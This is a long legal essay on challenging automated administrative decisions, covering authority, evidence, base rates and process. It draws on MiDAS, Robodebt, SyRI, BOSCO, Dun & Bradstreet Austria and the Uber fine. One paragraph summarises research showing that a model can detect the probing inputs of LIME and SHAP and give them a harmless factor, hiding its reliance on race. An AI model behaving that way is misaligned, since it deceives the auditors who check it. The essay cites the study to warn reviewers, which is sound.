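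An automated rule contains choices that people made when they designed it. Suppose a statute says that an office "may" reduce or stop a benefit if the claimant has undeclared income, and the office programs its system to stop the whole payment whenever that income exceeds 100 euros a month. No one considers the claimant's circumstances when the system stops a payment. According to Ferrari Zumbini, administrations increasingly exercise discretion in advance, through the design of the algorithm. She concludes that the traditional division between discretionary decisions and those the law fully determines is no longer adequate, and proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid.

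On one view, the 100-euro threshold is ordinary policy-making. Offices have long given their staff written guidelines, and English courts accept a general rule as long as the authority still listens to people who ask for an exception. Sales reports that judges increasingly value consistent policies. The UK Supreme Court has held that people can sometimes insist that the state apply its own internal policy to their applications. A program applies the threshold to everyone in the same way, which is hard for an office with hundreds of staff. Claimants can also see and criticise a published threshold, unlike the unwritten habits of individual officials.

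Others regard the threshold as an unlawful fetter because a program, unlike an official applying a guideline, cannot make an exception unless its designers allowed for the situation. A claimant whose "income" was a late payment for work done before her claim would lose the whole benefit, though an official might well have let her keep it. Sales quotes an older judgment under which an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". A separate problem arises if a contractor's engineer set the threshold because it produced a manageable number of cases, since the person to whom the statute gave the discretion then never exercised it, even in advance. Ferrari Zumbini raises this as a problem of legitimacy and democratic control.

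Both sides accept general rules with exceptions for unusual cases, but they disagree about when someone has to consider the exception. An office may say that an official with an open mind will consider any objection. Its critics can answer that the law requires the official to consider the case before deciding, and that many people never appeal. The critics have the better argument when the decision stops someone's main income, because the person goes without money before anyone has considered her circumstances. Where the law allows it, waiting for an objection is easier to defend for a small parking fine that the driver has not yet paid.

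German law is closer to the critics' view where section 35a applies. As worded, the section's test is whether the law gives the authority discretion, and an internal threshold does not remove that discretion.

### Whether the system stayed within its assigned task

A properly authorised system can still be used beyond its authorisation. The office may have approved the fraud model in the 900-euro case for referring claims to investigators, and someone may later have connected its flags to the payment system. If so, the woman could accept that the office was entitled to use the model but argue that it never authorised the model to stop payments. Sales makes a related argument that an official who uses a system's output for a decision it was not meant to support may be taking an irrelevant consideration into account, which is an error of law.

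People can go beyond their assigned task in the same way, as the DOGE team did. Under the executive orders, the team was supposed to advise agency heads. NEH's leadership first understood that it was looking for DEI-related grants, but the team later made clear that it would also target grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

To test whether the system was allowed to decide, a claimant needs the document that approved it, a description of what it now does, and the law in force on the day of the decision. The Australian job seekers would have found the fault by comparing the dates, because the law had changed the task the system was carrying out.

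### Why one ruling can defeat many decisions

A fault in authority is often the same in every file, whereas a successful challenge to the evidence usually helps only the claimant who brought it, because the wage record in the next file may be correct. In the humanities case, the government argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether its DEI label was accurate. McMahon rejected this argument because the labels had led to cancellation whether or not they were accurate, and the question of DOGE's power had the same answer for every grant. She allowed the case to proceed as a class action and annulled the cancellations together, without judging the merits of any project.

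A successful argument about discretion does not always make the whole system unlawful. Sales points to a 2021 ruling in which the UK Supreme Court considered when a policy is unlawful as a whole. A court asks whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. A general risk of unfairness is not enough to make the policy unlawful. A system that lets officials override the result might therefore survive, even if one claimant wins because nobody considered using the override in her case. A system without an override is more vulnerable. English courts also have no formal procedure for hearing all the claims about one algorithm together, so Sales suggests using pilot cases or group litigation.

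Courts can be cautious about the remedy when many people are affected. Judges have said that the prospect of chaos will not stop them from enforcing the law, but Sales found it hard to identify cases in which a court ordered relief that it expected to cause chaos. He suggests that courts could give the authority time to correct a system that generally works well. Claimants could then win on the law but still have to wait for their own cases to be corrected.

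### Why the same result can return

A ruling on authority does not settle what the right decision would have been. The legislature can then authorise the software, or the office can give the cases to an official who considers them properly, and the claimant may get the same outcome. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, but she did not order it to pay the grants at once. The NEH can still end a grant on lawful and individual grounds.

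The NEH cannot cancel the grants again for the reasons DOGE used, largely because McMahon also found violations of free speech and equal protection. If DOGE's lack of authority had been the only fault, the NEH's chairperson could have reviewed the list and tried to cancel many of the same grants, within the limits of the agency's statute and federal grant rules. Those limits may be strict. According to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration cannot end grants already awarded solely because of the president's current priorities, and refused to pause that judgment.

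Suppose that in the 900-euro case the office stops the payment in January, and the woman wins her appeal at the end of March because no law allowed software to stop it. The office owes her 2,700 euros for the three months. In April an official opens her file, hears her explanation, decides that the wages were hers and lawfully stops the benefit. Depending on the benefit rules, the office may also be able to reclaim the 2,700 euros. She should therefore challenge the evidence as well as the software's authority, because a finding that the wages belong to someone else would leave the official with no reason to stop the payment again.

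## Appeals on evidence: were the facts and inferences right?

An automated decision can go wrong on the evidence in four ways. The input data may be wrong. The data may be accurate but belong to another person. The model or rule that turns the data into a conclusion may be faulty. Or a score may be statistically sound but still not fit the individual. Each fault requires different proof, so an appellant who attacks the wrong one can lose a good case.

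### What proves each fault

Wrong input data is usually the easiest fault to prove, because a better record often exists. A payslip, a bank statement and the employer's corrected return should prove that someone earned 150 euros, not the 1,500 the employer first reported. Wrong dates and missing entries can do as much damage as wrong amounts. HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for some parents because its travel data recorded their departure from the country but not their return.

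In the 900-euro case, the woman says the data belongs to somebody else. Her payslips help, but they cover only the job she admits to, and an official may suspect she has a second one. She needs evidence that separates the two people. She should ask which details the program compared. If it matched her name and date of birth but ignored her social security number, the number on the wage record may be enough to clear her. A letter from the employer in the register, confirming that it never employed anyone with her number, would be better still.

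A faulty rule can produce a wrong result from accurate data about the right person. The appellant can prove this by applying the rule to the true facts and showing that the result contradicts the law. Other people's files can also serve as evidence, because the same rule will have produced the same error in all of them. Proof of the fault can therefore help those people as well as the appellant. The difficulty is finding out what the rule is, and access to a system's logic is mainly a matter for appeals on process.

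An appellant whose score is statistically sound gains little by attacking the model. Suppose claimants who change their address and bank account in the same month commit fraud more often than others, and a model flags a woman because she did both. If she had just left a violent partner, the pattern would not apply to her. She would have to explain why she moved, support the explanation with a new tenancy agreement or a letter from a shelter, and ask an official to decide on those facts.

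### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. It often decides automated cases, because a program may act on a discrepancy that nobody has investigated, sometimes years after a claimant threw away her payslips.

Carney (2018) explains in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that in Australia the agency must prove a welfare debt by showing that it paid more than the person was entitled to. A debt exists only if a provision of the Social Security Act creates one, and none does so merely because two databases disagree. Carney relies on *McDonald*, a 1984 Federal Court case, for the rule that there is no debt if the agency cannot produce enough material. He also cites the *Briginshaw* principle, under which a grave allegation requires more than "inexact proofs" and "indirect inferences".

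De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven legal systems would handle hypothetical cases. In one, an algorithm flags an unemployed man as a possible fraudster, and the benefits office tells him to prove that he is unemployed or repay his benefit with a penalty. In a German court, he would bear the burden of proof in the repayment dispute and would lose if he could not prove he was unemployed. If he were charged with benefit fraud, the prosecution would have to prove its case. For an automated tax demand, De Bellis reports that the Estonian authority would have to prove that its decision was accurate, while in France both sides would have to prove their claims.

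The woman in the 900-euro case therefore needs to know exactly what the office alleges. If it says only that she no longer qualifies, she may have to document her income. If it accuses her of fraud, she can insist that the office prove that she had undeclared earnings and, where the law requires intent, that she concealed them deliberately.

Software can reverse the burden of proof in practice without any change in the law. If a program sends a questionnaire and treats silence as an admission, the claimant has to disprove an accusation that the agency never proved. The systems in Michigan and Australia both worked this way.

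### How far a reviewer relies on the decision-maker's findings

A reviewer may defer to the decision-maker, which means giving weight to its view of the facts, but some courts defer very little. Zußner (2026), in *Case 3*, considered how Austrian law would treat an algorithm that assigns teachers to posts. The administrative court would have to examine the facts independently and give its own reasons, and it would act unlawfully if it simply adopted the algorithm's result. English judges, who seldom resolve disputes of fact in judicial review, leave far more to the decision-maker. Under the American substantial evidence test, a court may accept a finding that the record adequately supports, even if the court would have reached a different one.

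Courts have less reason to defer to a decision when no official has looked at the file. They usually defer because an official has weighed the documents or questioned the claimant, and nobody did either before the social security office stopped the woman's payment. The office could answer that specialists designed and tested its model. That may justify trusting the model in ordinary cases, but it does not show that this wage record is hers.

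Reviewers also differ in whether they can correct a figure. De Bellis found that courts in Germany, France and Austria could set the right amount of tax themselves. A British court would quash the decision, and a Dutch court could order the authority to decide again within a set period. An appellant who disputes an amount may therefore win in a British court and still have to wait for the authority to recalculate it.

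### How often a flag is right

Fraud models often estimate probabilities, and the share of their flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest claimants. It would flag 5,850 people, of whom 900, or about 15%, had committed fraud.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
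| Committing fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.154

The result surprises many people because the model sounds good. It classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claimants correctly, so the office could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of honest claimants it flags outnumber the 90% of fraudulent claimants it catches. The fact that the model flags only 5% of honest people does not mean that a flagged person has a 95% chance of being guilty.

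An appellant can use the calculation to show that the flag alone does not make fraud probable. If the office had to prove fraud on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, it would need a probability above 50%. An office that stopped every flagged payment would cut off more than five honest people for each fraudulent one. The calculation may also help an appellant who asks for a pause, since the likelihood of success counts in that decision.

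A flagged claimant is about fifteen times as likely to be committing fraud as the average claimant, so the office has good reason to open the appellant's file, and the calculation does not show that she is honest. Investigators who checked all 5,850 flagged claims would find 900 cases of fraud, compared with about 59 if they checked the same number of claims at random.

The 15% also applies to a flagged person about whom nothing else is known, and her own evidence can change it a great deal. Suppose 90% of honest flagged claimants can produce documents that explain the discrepancy, and 10% of fraudulent ones can produce convincing false documents. Then 4,455 honest people and 90 fraudulent ones have documents, so the probability that an appellant with documents committed fraud is about 2%. A confession would move the probability just as far in the other direction.

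The share of flags that are right depends on how common fraud is among the claimants, as well as on the model. If the office used the same model on 100,000 claimants of whom 20% were committing fraud, 82% of the flags would be right. To use this argument, an appellant needs her own office's figures, and the office may not know how much fraud goes undetected. A later review of the flagged cases is better evidence, and Michigan's unemployment agency eventually carried one out.

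### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in about 2013. It compared claims with wage and other records, and could take a case from the first discrepancy to the seizure of a tax refund without human involvement. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions with a set result for each answer.

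When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. Failure to reply in time led to a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

The District Court noted in another ruling in the case that a finding of fraud under Michigan law requires an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS was not programmed to determine intent. The rule was faulty even when the wage data was correct, because a person may leave a letter unanswered for many reasons other than guilt.

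A second MiDAS rule spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week of the quarter, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same litigation. Someone who worked in January and February, lost her job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have earned wages while unemployed.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account. More than a year later, the agency demanded $34,475, made up of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount. The agency's witness believed that examiners had been involved in her case. But the court observed that staff used the same logic trees as the program, so either would find fraud if a claimant failed to reply.

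The first review covered only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of the findings reviewed were wrong. Michigan Building Trades (2017), a trade union body, put the number at 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Talent Investment Agency, August 2017) gives the full results of the agency's review of 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer program had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In all, it reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to a count by the news service MIRS.

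These figures measure wrongful findings of fraud, so they do not show that 85% of the claimants were entitled to all their benefits. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. The lower rate for investigated cases suggests that human involvement helped, although investigators may have received different cases. Even so, a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud in 44% of the cases reviewed is a poor model of human oversight.

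The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later refunded more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In the federal case, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

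On 29 January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement of a class action in the state courts, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people share the money, which comes to about $6,700 each before any legal costs. A time limit kept the class small compared with the number of reversed findings. Legal News reported that only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could join.

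### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Australian government took income figures from the tax office, divided them evenly across the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what people had reported while on benefits. Anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it. If they did not, the government decided they owed a debt.

The debt could be false even if the tax figures were accurate. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would wrongly attribute A$500 of undeclared income to each fortnight she was on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

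According to Carney, before Robodebt the agency responsible, Centrelink, had raised debts in only 7% of cases where the tax data did not match, and only after checking what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips going back as far as 2010, sometimes from employers that had closed.

Deanna Amato's test case shows how wrong the average could be. Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address, and when she did not reply, it raised a debt of A$2,754, including a 10% penalty, and took her tax refund. After she sued, it used its legal powers to obtain records from her former employer and her bank. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to the *Explainer* (2019) from Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. The government then conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. According to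 the court's order, as reported by The Canberra Times, the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in that amount.

A class action followed. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant income. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay another A$112 million, including legal costs.

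The claimants reopened the settlement after a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, uncovered documents about what officials had known. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new amount, up to A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The company that funded the litigation will receive A$35 million of the compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to the broadcaster SBS.

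Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people from whom the government recovered an invalid debt or more than they owed. It is A$1,000 for other eligible claimants, who must show that the debt caused them a loss. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury, but it requires evidence. As of October 2026, fixed payments were due between that month and March 2027, and individual payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

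### Whether an error rate counts as evidence in one case

If a Michigan claimant had appealed in 2018 and quoted the review's conclusion that 85% of the computer's fraud findings did not stand, the agency could have objected that her case might be among the other 15%. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in the federal case, conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. She later signed a settlement admitting fraud, so the 85% error rate would have been a poor guide to her case.

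Carney used similar reasoning against the government. He argued that you cannot work out individual amounts from their average unless they are all the same, just as you cannot work out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26. If a general figure cannot prove what one person earned in one fortnight, it seems inconsistent to let a claimant use a general figure to prove that the agency was wrong about her.

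Where the agency bears the burden of proving fraud, the claimant's best reply is that she need only show that its evidence falls short. She can concede that the error rate is not evidence of her own conduct and still use it to show how much weight the flag deserves, just as a driver might point out that a type of speed camera often gives false readings. An agency that relies on a flag assumes that its flags are generally right, so it cannot reasonably exclude figures that test that assumption.

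The agency's best reply is to accept this and apply it to good models too. If a 15% success rate weakens a flag, a 95% success rate should strengthen one, perhaps enough to meet the civil standard without further evidence. General figures do sometimes count. Before Robodebt, Centrelink occasionally used averaging, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the answer reliable, as the royal commission noted in a passage quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The appeals tribunal accepted averaging in 114 cases in which it found the method appropriate in the circumstances, The Canberra Times reported, although in 431 others it was not satisfied with debts calculated that way. (A minister put the second number at 424, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.)

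But Centrelink's earlier practice combined the average with information about the individual, such as signs of a steady wage. The 2021 declarations also distinguished between using an average alone and combining it with such information. An innocent person cannot rebut a percentage on its own, because it would be the same whatever she had done, while a payslip would have been different if she had earned more. An agency that acted on a 95% success rate alone would also knowingly find against one innocent person for every nineteen guilty ones. That is hard to defend when the agency could get better evidence by sending a letter, as it could in Amato's case.

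The claimant therefore has the better argument when the flag is the agency's only evidence. A high error rate can justify a reviewer's decision to set the flag aside and ask for evidence about the claimant herself. Once the agency produces that evidence, the error rate matters much less, and the claimant has to respond with facts of her own.

She also has to use the rate for cases like hers. A Michigan claimant whose file had also gone to an investigator would have overstated her case by quoting the 85%, since the agency reversed only 44% of the findings in such files. The review gave no separate figure for people who had answered the questionnaire, and their rate may have differed from both.

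## Appeals on process: notice, reasons, hearing and human review

A person who appeals on process challenges how the decision-maker reached its decision. Before an office stops a payment, it should normally tell the claimant what it has found, give its reasons, let her see the material behind them, listen to her answer and have someone with real authority consider the case. Software can stop a payment without any of these steps, so a fully automated decision often gives an appellant several process arguments.

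A decision can stand despite a proven breach. England, like the United States and France, has a rule that excuses harmless errors. Since 2015 the High Court has generally had to refuse a remedy in judicial review if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the error. The woman in the 900-euro case should therefore state what she would have told the office if it had asked, and enclose the proof. Otherwise the office can reply that asking her would have changed nothing.

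### Notice

To appeal, a person needs to know that a decision was made and that software made it, but many people are never told about the software. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about solely automated decisions, the logic behind them and their likely consequences. A message saying only that an account is closed does not meet that duty. People may also not know their rights. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

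Notice can also fail because it never reaches the person, as when Centrelink wrote to Deanna Amato at an old address. An appellant in that position should ask for the record of where and when the message went and whether anyone opened it.

Defective notice seldom shows that a decision was wrong, and a court may excuse it if the person found out in time to appeal. The challenge is much stronger if the defect made the person miss their only chance to respond. In many countries, the time limit for an appeal starts only when the authority properly notifies the person of the decision, so defective notice can also allow an appeal that would otherwise be too late.

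### Reasons

A usable reason for flagging a claim would identify the wage record, the month and the rule that the office applied to the record. "The system flagged your claim" identifies only the source of the accusation, so the claimant has nothing to answer.

De Bellis compared how eleven legal systems would treat a decision justified only by the use of an algorithm. In the hypothetical case, a data-mining program sends a demand for more tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud to a taxpayer whose income and tax payments were the same as the year before. The taxpayer could defeat the penalty in all eleven systems, but the legal flaw in the decision differs between them.

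| Legal system | Fault | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | No reasons | Council of State case law and a 2025 law on AI |
| Spain | No reasons | An unreasoned tax decision is invalid |
| Netherlands | No reasons | General Administrative Law Act |
| European Union | No reasons | Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, if the decision was not fully automated |
| United Kingdom | Probably no reasons | Fairness, since there is no general duty to give reasons |
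| United States | No reasons | The rule against arbitrary or capricious decisions |
| Austria | Algorithmic error | The Federal Fiscal Court annuls the decision as unlawful |
| Germany | No evidence | A criminal court would decide the fraud charge, and could not use the algorithm as evidence |
| Estonia | Accuracy not proved | Automation is lawful only if software can verify the legal conditions |
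| France | Contested claims not proved | The tax authority and the taxpayer must each prove their claims |
| China | No reasons or no evidence | Burdensome decisions may not rest on technology alone |

The EU has no power to tax, so the entry on it covers the penalties it can impose in other fields, such as banking. De Bellis considers a fully automated EU decision unlawful simply because no human took part.

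The difference between the two groups matters most after the taxpayer wins. An authority that loses for lack of reasons may be able to supply them and reissue the same penalty, but one that loses for lack of evidence has to find some before it can do so. This taxpayer should therefore argue both, and point out that the missing explanation is more suspicious because the income did not change.

In some systems, the authority can correct its reasoning before a case reaches court. Dutch taxpayers, for example, must first ask the tax authority to consider the matter afresh. De Bellis sees a wider shift, with authorities increasingly giving reasons for automated decisions during administrative review rather than with the decision itself. Review can correct mistakes quickly and cheaply, but giving reasons this late forces people to write their first appeal without knowing what they have to answer.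 A fair review should therefore let them respond again once they have the reasons.

### The explanation owed for a credit score

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what companies must explain about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit ratings, found that she could not afford it. Yet the score Dun & Bradstreet later sent her indicated very good credit, and the company explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

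An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, or at least better grounds for withholding one. The company sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided she had already received enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert said she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value given to each of her characteristics, and the range within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

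The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. If there really were two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet, the company in the case, also had to explain the difference.

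A company can no longer withhold information just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret.

The Court said expressly that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest the decision. But a failure to explain does not by itself entitle CK to a phone contract, and the Court's answer came more than five years after the first ruling. The Court treated the accuracy of personal data separately, under the general right to obtain a copy of that data. An appellant should ask for the data and the explanation in the same letter, because a clear explanation of how a lender used a false debt will not show that the debt is false.

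### Access to the code

The Court of Justice said that an algorithm was too complicated to serve as an explanation. Just over four months later, the Spanish Supreme Court heard the BOSCO case, and it went on to hold that an explanation could not replace the algorithm. The two rulings are compatible because CK, the claimant before the Court of Justice, wanted to understand a decision about herself, while the Spanish claimant wanted to check whether a program followed the law.

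BOSCO is a government application that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. In most cases it reports only whether the customer meets the conditions, not which one they failed. Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for information about the program in 2018. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts that in 2019 the foundation revealed errors that had denied the discount to people who were entitled to it.

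Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the source code. Two courts agreed, accepting that publishing the code would infringe the state's intellectual property and help attackers find flaws that might let them reach tax records or learn who had suffered gender-based violence. The courts also reasoned that people could challenge an unlawful refusal without seeing the program that produced it.

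The Supreme Court reversed those rulings on 11 September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). It held that a functional description would not let anyone check exactly whether the code matched the legal conditions. It also found that the government had not described the security risks in enough detail and that outside scrutiny could improve security. The judges noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. They gave weight to the lack of reasons for refusals, which made complaints harder to bring and errors harder to find, and to the repetition of an automated error across many cases.

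The court decided a claim for access to information, so it did not overturn any refusal of the discount. It said that transparency "may" sometimes require disclosing source code, so the result could be different for another system. Civio won the case but reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

The code of the fraud model in the 900-euro case would be harder to obtain than BOSCO's. A list of fraud indicators might help people cheat, whereas BOSCO's code should reveal little that would, because the conditions for the electricity discount are already public. Under French law, an authority must tell a person on request how far an algorithm contributed to an individual decision, which criteria it used and how it weighted them. Authorities must also disclose source code. An exception protects the investigation and prevention of offences, and De Bellis concludes that it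 would keep the code of a tax or benefit fraud algorithm secret.

Dutch courts have also let the state withhold the risk models and indicators it uses against fraud, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. That secrecy counted against the state in 2020, when a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The court did not order disclosure, but held that without the information it could not establish that the intrusion into private life was justified, and declared the legislation behind the system incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. An appellant who cannot obtain the model can likewise ask the court to count the missing information against the party that withheld it. She can also ask for statistics, such as the number of warnings by nationality, which Dutch and Austrian authorities may have to provide even when the code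 stays secret.

American courts consider access to information about automated decisions under the constitutional right to due process. Idaho cited trade secrets when it refused to disclose how a program calculated Medicaid benefits for adults with developmental disabilities. A federal court ruled in 2023 that applicants must have access to the proprietary information about the assessment tool. The state also had to ensure that a person was available to help them challenge the result.

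Teachers in Houston had raised a similar objection to software that rated them by their pupils' test results. The school district could use low ratings to end their contracts, but the company behind the software kept its calculations secret from both the teachers and the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had acknowledged that it could not correct one teacher's score without a new calculation that might change everyone else's. The judge rejected the teachers' other main constitutional claims. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

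In the Houston case, the court did not find that any teacher's score was wrong. If the problem is that nobody can check a result, requiring the appellant to prove an error first would make the procedural right useless. Courts should therefore hesitate to call a refusal of access harmless when the withheld material is needed to determine whether the refusal caused harm.

The AI Act may add little protection for people accused of fraud. De Bellis reads Annex III's exception for systems that detect financial fraud as covering the unemployment benefit algorithm in another of the hypothetical cases. On that reading, the claimant would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The claimant could reasonably answer that the exception appears in the entry on credit scoring, while public benefits have a separate entry.

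### What an explanation can prove

Suppose the social security office stops a payment whenever a risk score reaches 60. The woman's score is 65, made up of points for three facts in her file.

| Fact in the file | Points | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages under her name that she did not declare | 30 | 35 |
| Recent change of address | 20 | 45 |
| New bank account | 15 | 50 |

The office could explain the decision in the way the Court of Justice suggested, by telling her that she would have kept her payment if the wages had not been in the register. She would then know what to dispute. But the score would also have fallen below 60 without the new bank account. If the office told her only that, which is true, she might spend her appeal explaining why she changed banks. She should ask for every factor that counted against her and the weight each was given.

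Even the full table would not show whether she earned the wages, or why an undeclared wage should count for twice as much as a new bank account. An explanation describes how the system got from its data to its result. It can expose an unlawful rule or an obviously wrong entry, but it does not otherwise show whether the data is true.

Explanations are less reliable still when a second program has to produce them. Many machine-learning models are too complex to display as a table of points, so engineers use methods that alter the input slightly, measure how the output changes and estimate which factors mattered. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) attacked two of the most common methods, using a model built to classify criminal defendants by race. The model could recognise the artificial inputs that these methods generate and classify those by a harmless factor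 instead. The resulting explanations could hide the model's use of race in classifying real people.

Few benefits offices are likely to cheat in this way, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation does not prove how a model treats real cases. The expert in Vienna had found a better test, in which CK would compare her score with others from the same formula and see whether the explanation predicted them. A reviewer with access to the system can go further by correcting the disputed entry, running the case again and seeing whether the flag disappears.

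### A chance to answer

A decision-maker breaches the right to a hearing if it gives the person no realistic opportunity to respond. She has to know the allegation, have time to find documents, and be able to give an answer that somebody will read. A form with three boxes to tick is inadequate if none of them lets her say that she has been mistaken for someone else.

De Bellis reports that American courts would be less likely to find a due process violation if an algorithm only flagged someone and the agency then asked for documents. The programs that lost in court had demanded payment immediately. In 2016 a federal appeals court also applied due process to a system that automatically disqualified people from food assistance when it matched them with a criminal justice notice. In the United Kingdom, giving the person an opportunity to provide evidence would count in the authority's favour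 when a court assessed whether the authority had interfered too far with the person's property.

Another hypothetical case concerns a heavily tattooed football supporter whom a predictive policing system has marked as a possible hooligan. After someone accuses him of assault, he is immediately banned from sports events. An American court would expect notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. A British court could treat the lack of both a hearing and any administrative review as a breach of his human rights. He would not have to prove first that he was innocent.

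The lack of a hearing is often the process argument most likely to defeat a decision, because the person can usually show what she would have said. The woman in the 900-euro case would have said that the wages were somebody else's. If the wages had been hers and the law required the office to stop the whole payment, the office could argue that a hearing would have made no difference. But if the law let the office reduce the payment instead, she might have persuaded it to do so, and the lack of a hearing would still matter. Whether the hearing has to come before execution depends on the rules about pausing a decision.

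### Human involvement and the Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber, the ride-hailing company, for making decisions about workers' income without human involvement. Only Ireland's 1.2 billion euro fine against Meta in 2023 had been larger under the GDPR.

The case began in France, where 171 drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the French data protection authority in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation, in cooperation with the French one, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Following the same complaint, the Dutch authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers properly and 290 million euros for sending their data to the United States (CNIL, *Automated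 decisions*, 2026).

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings, and temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare and drivers who seemed to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation.

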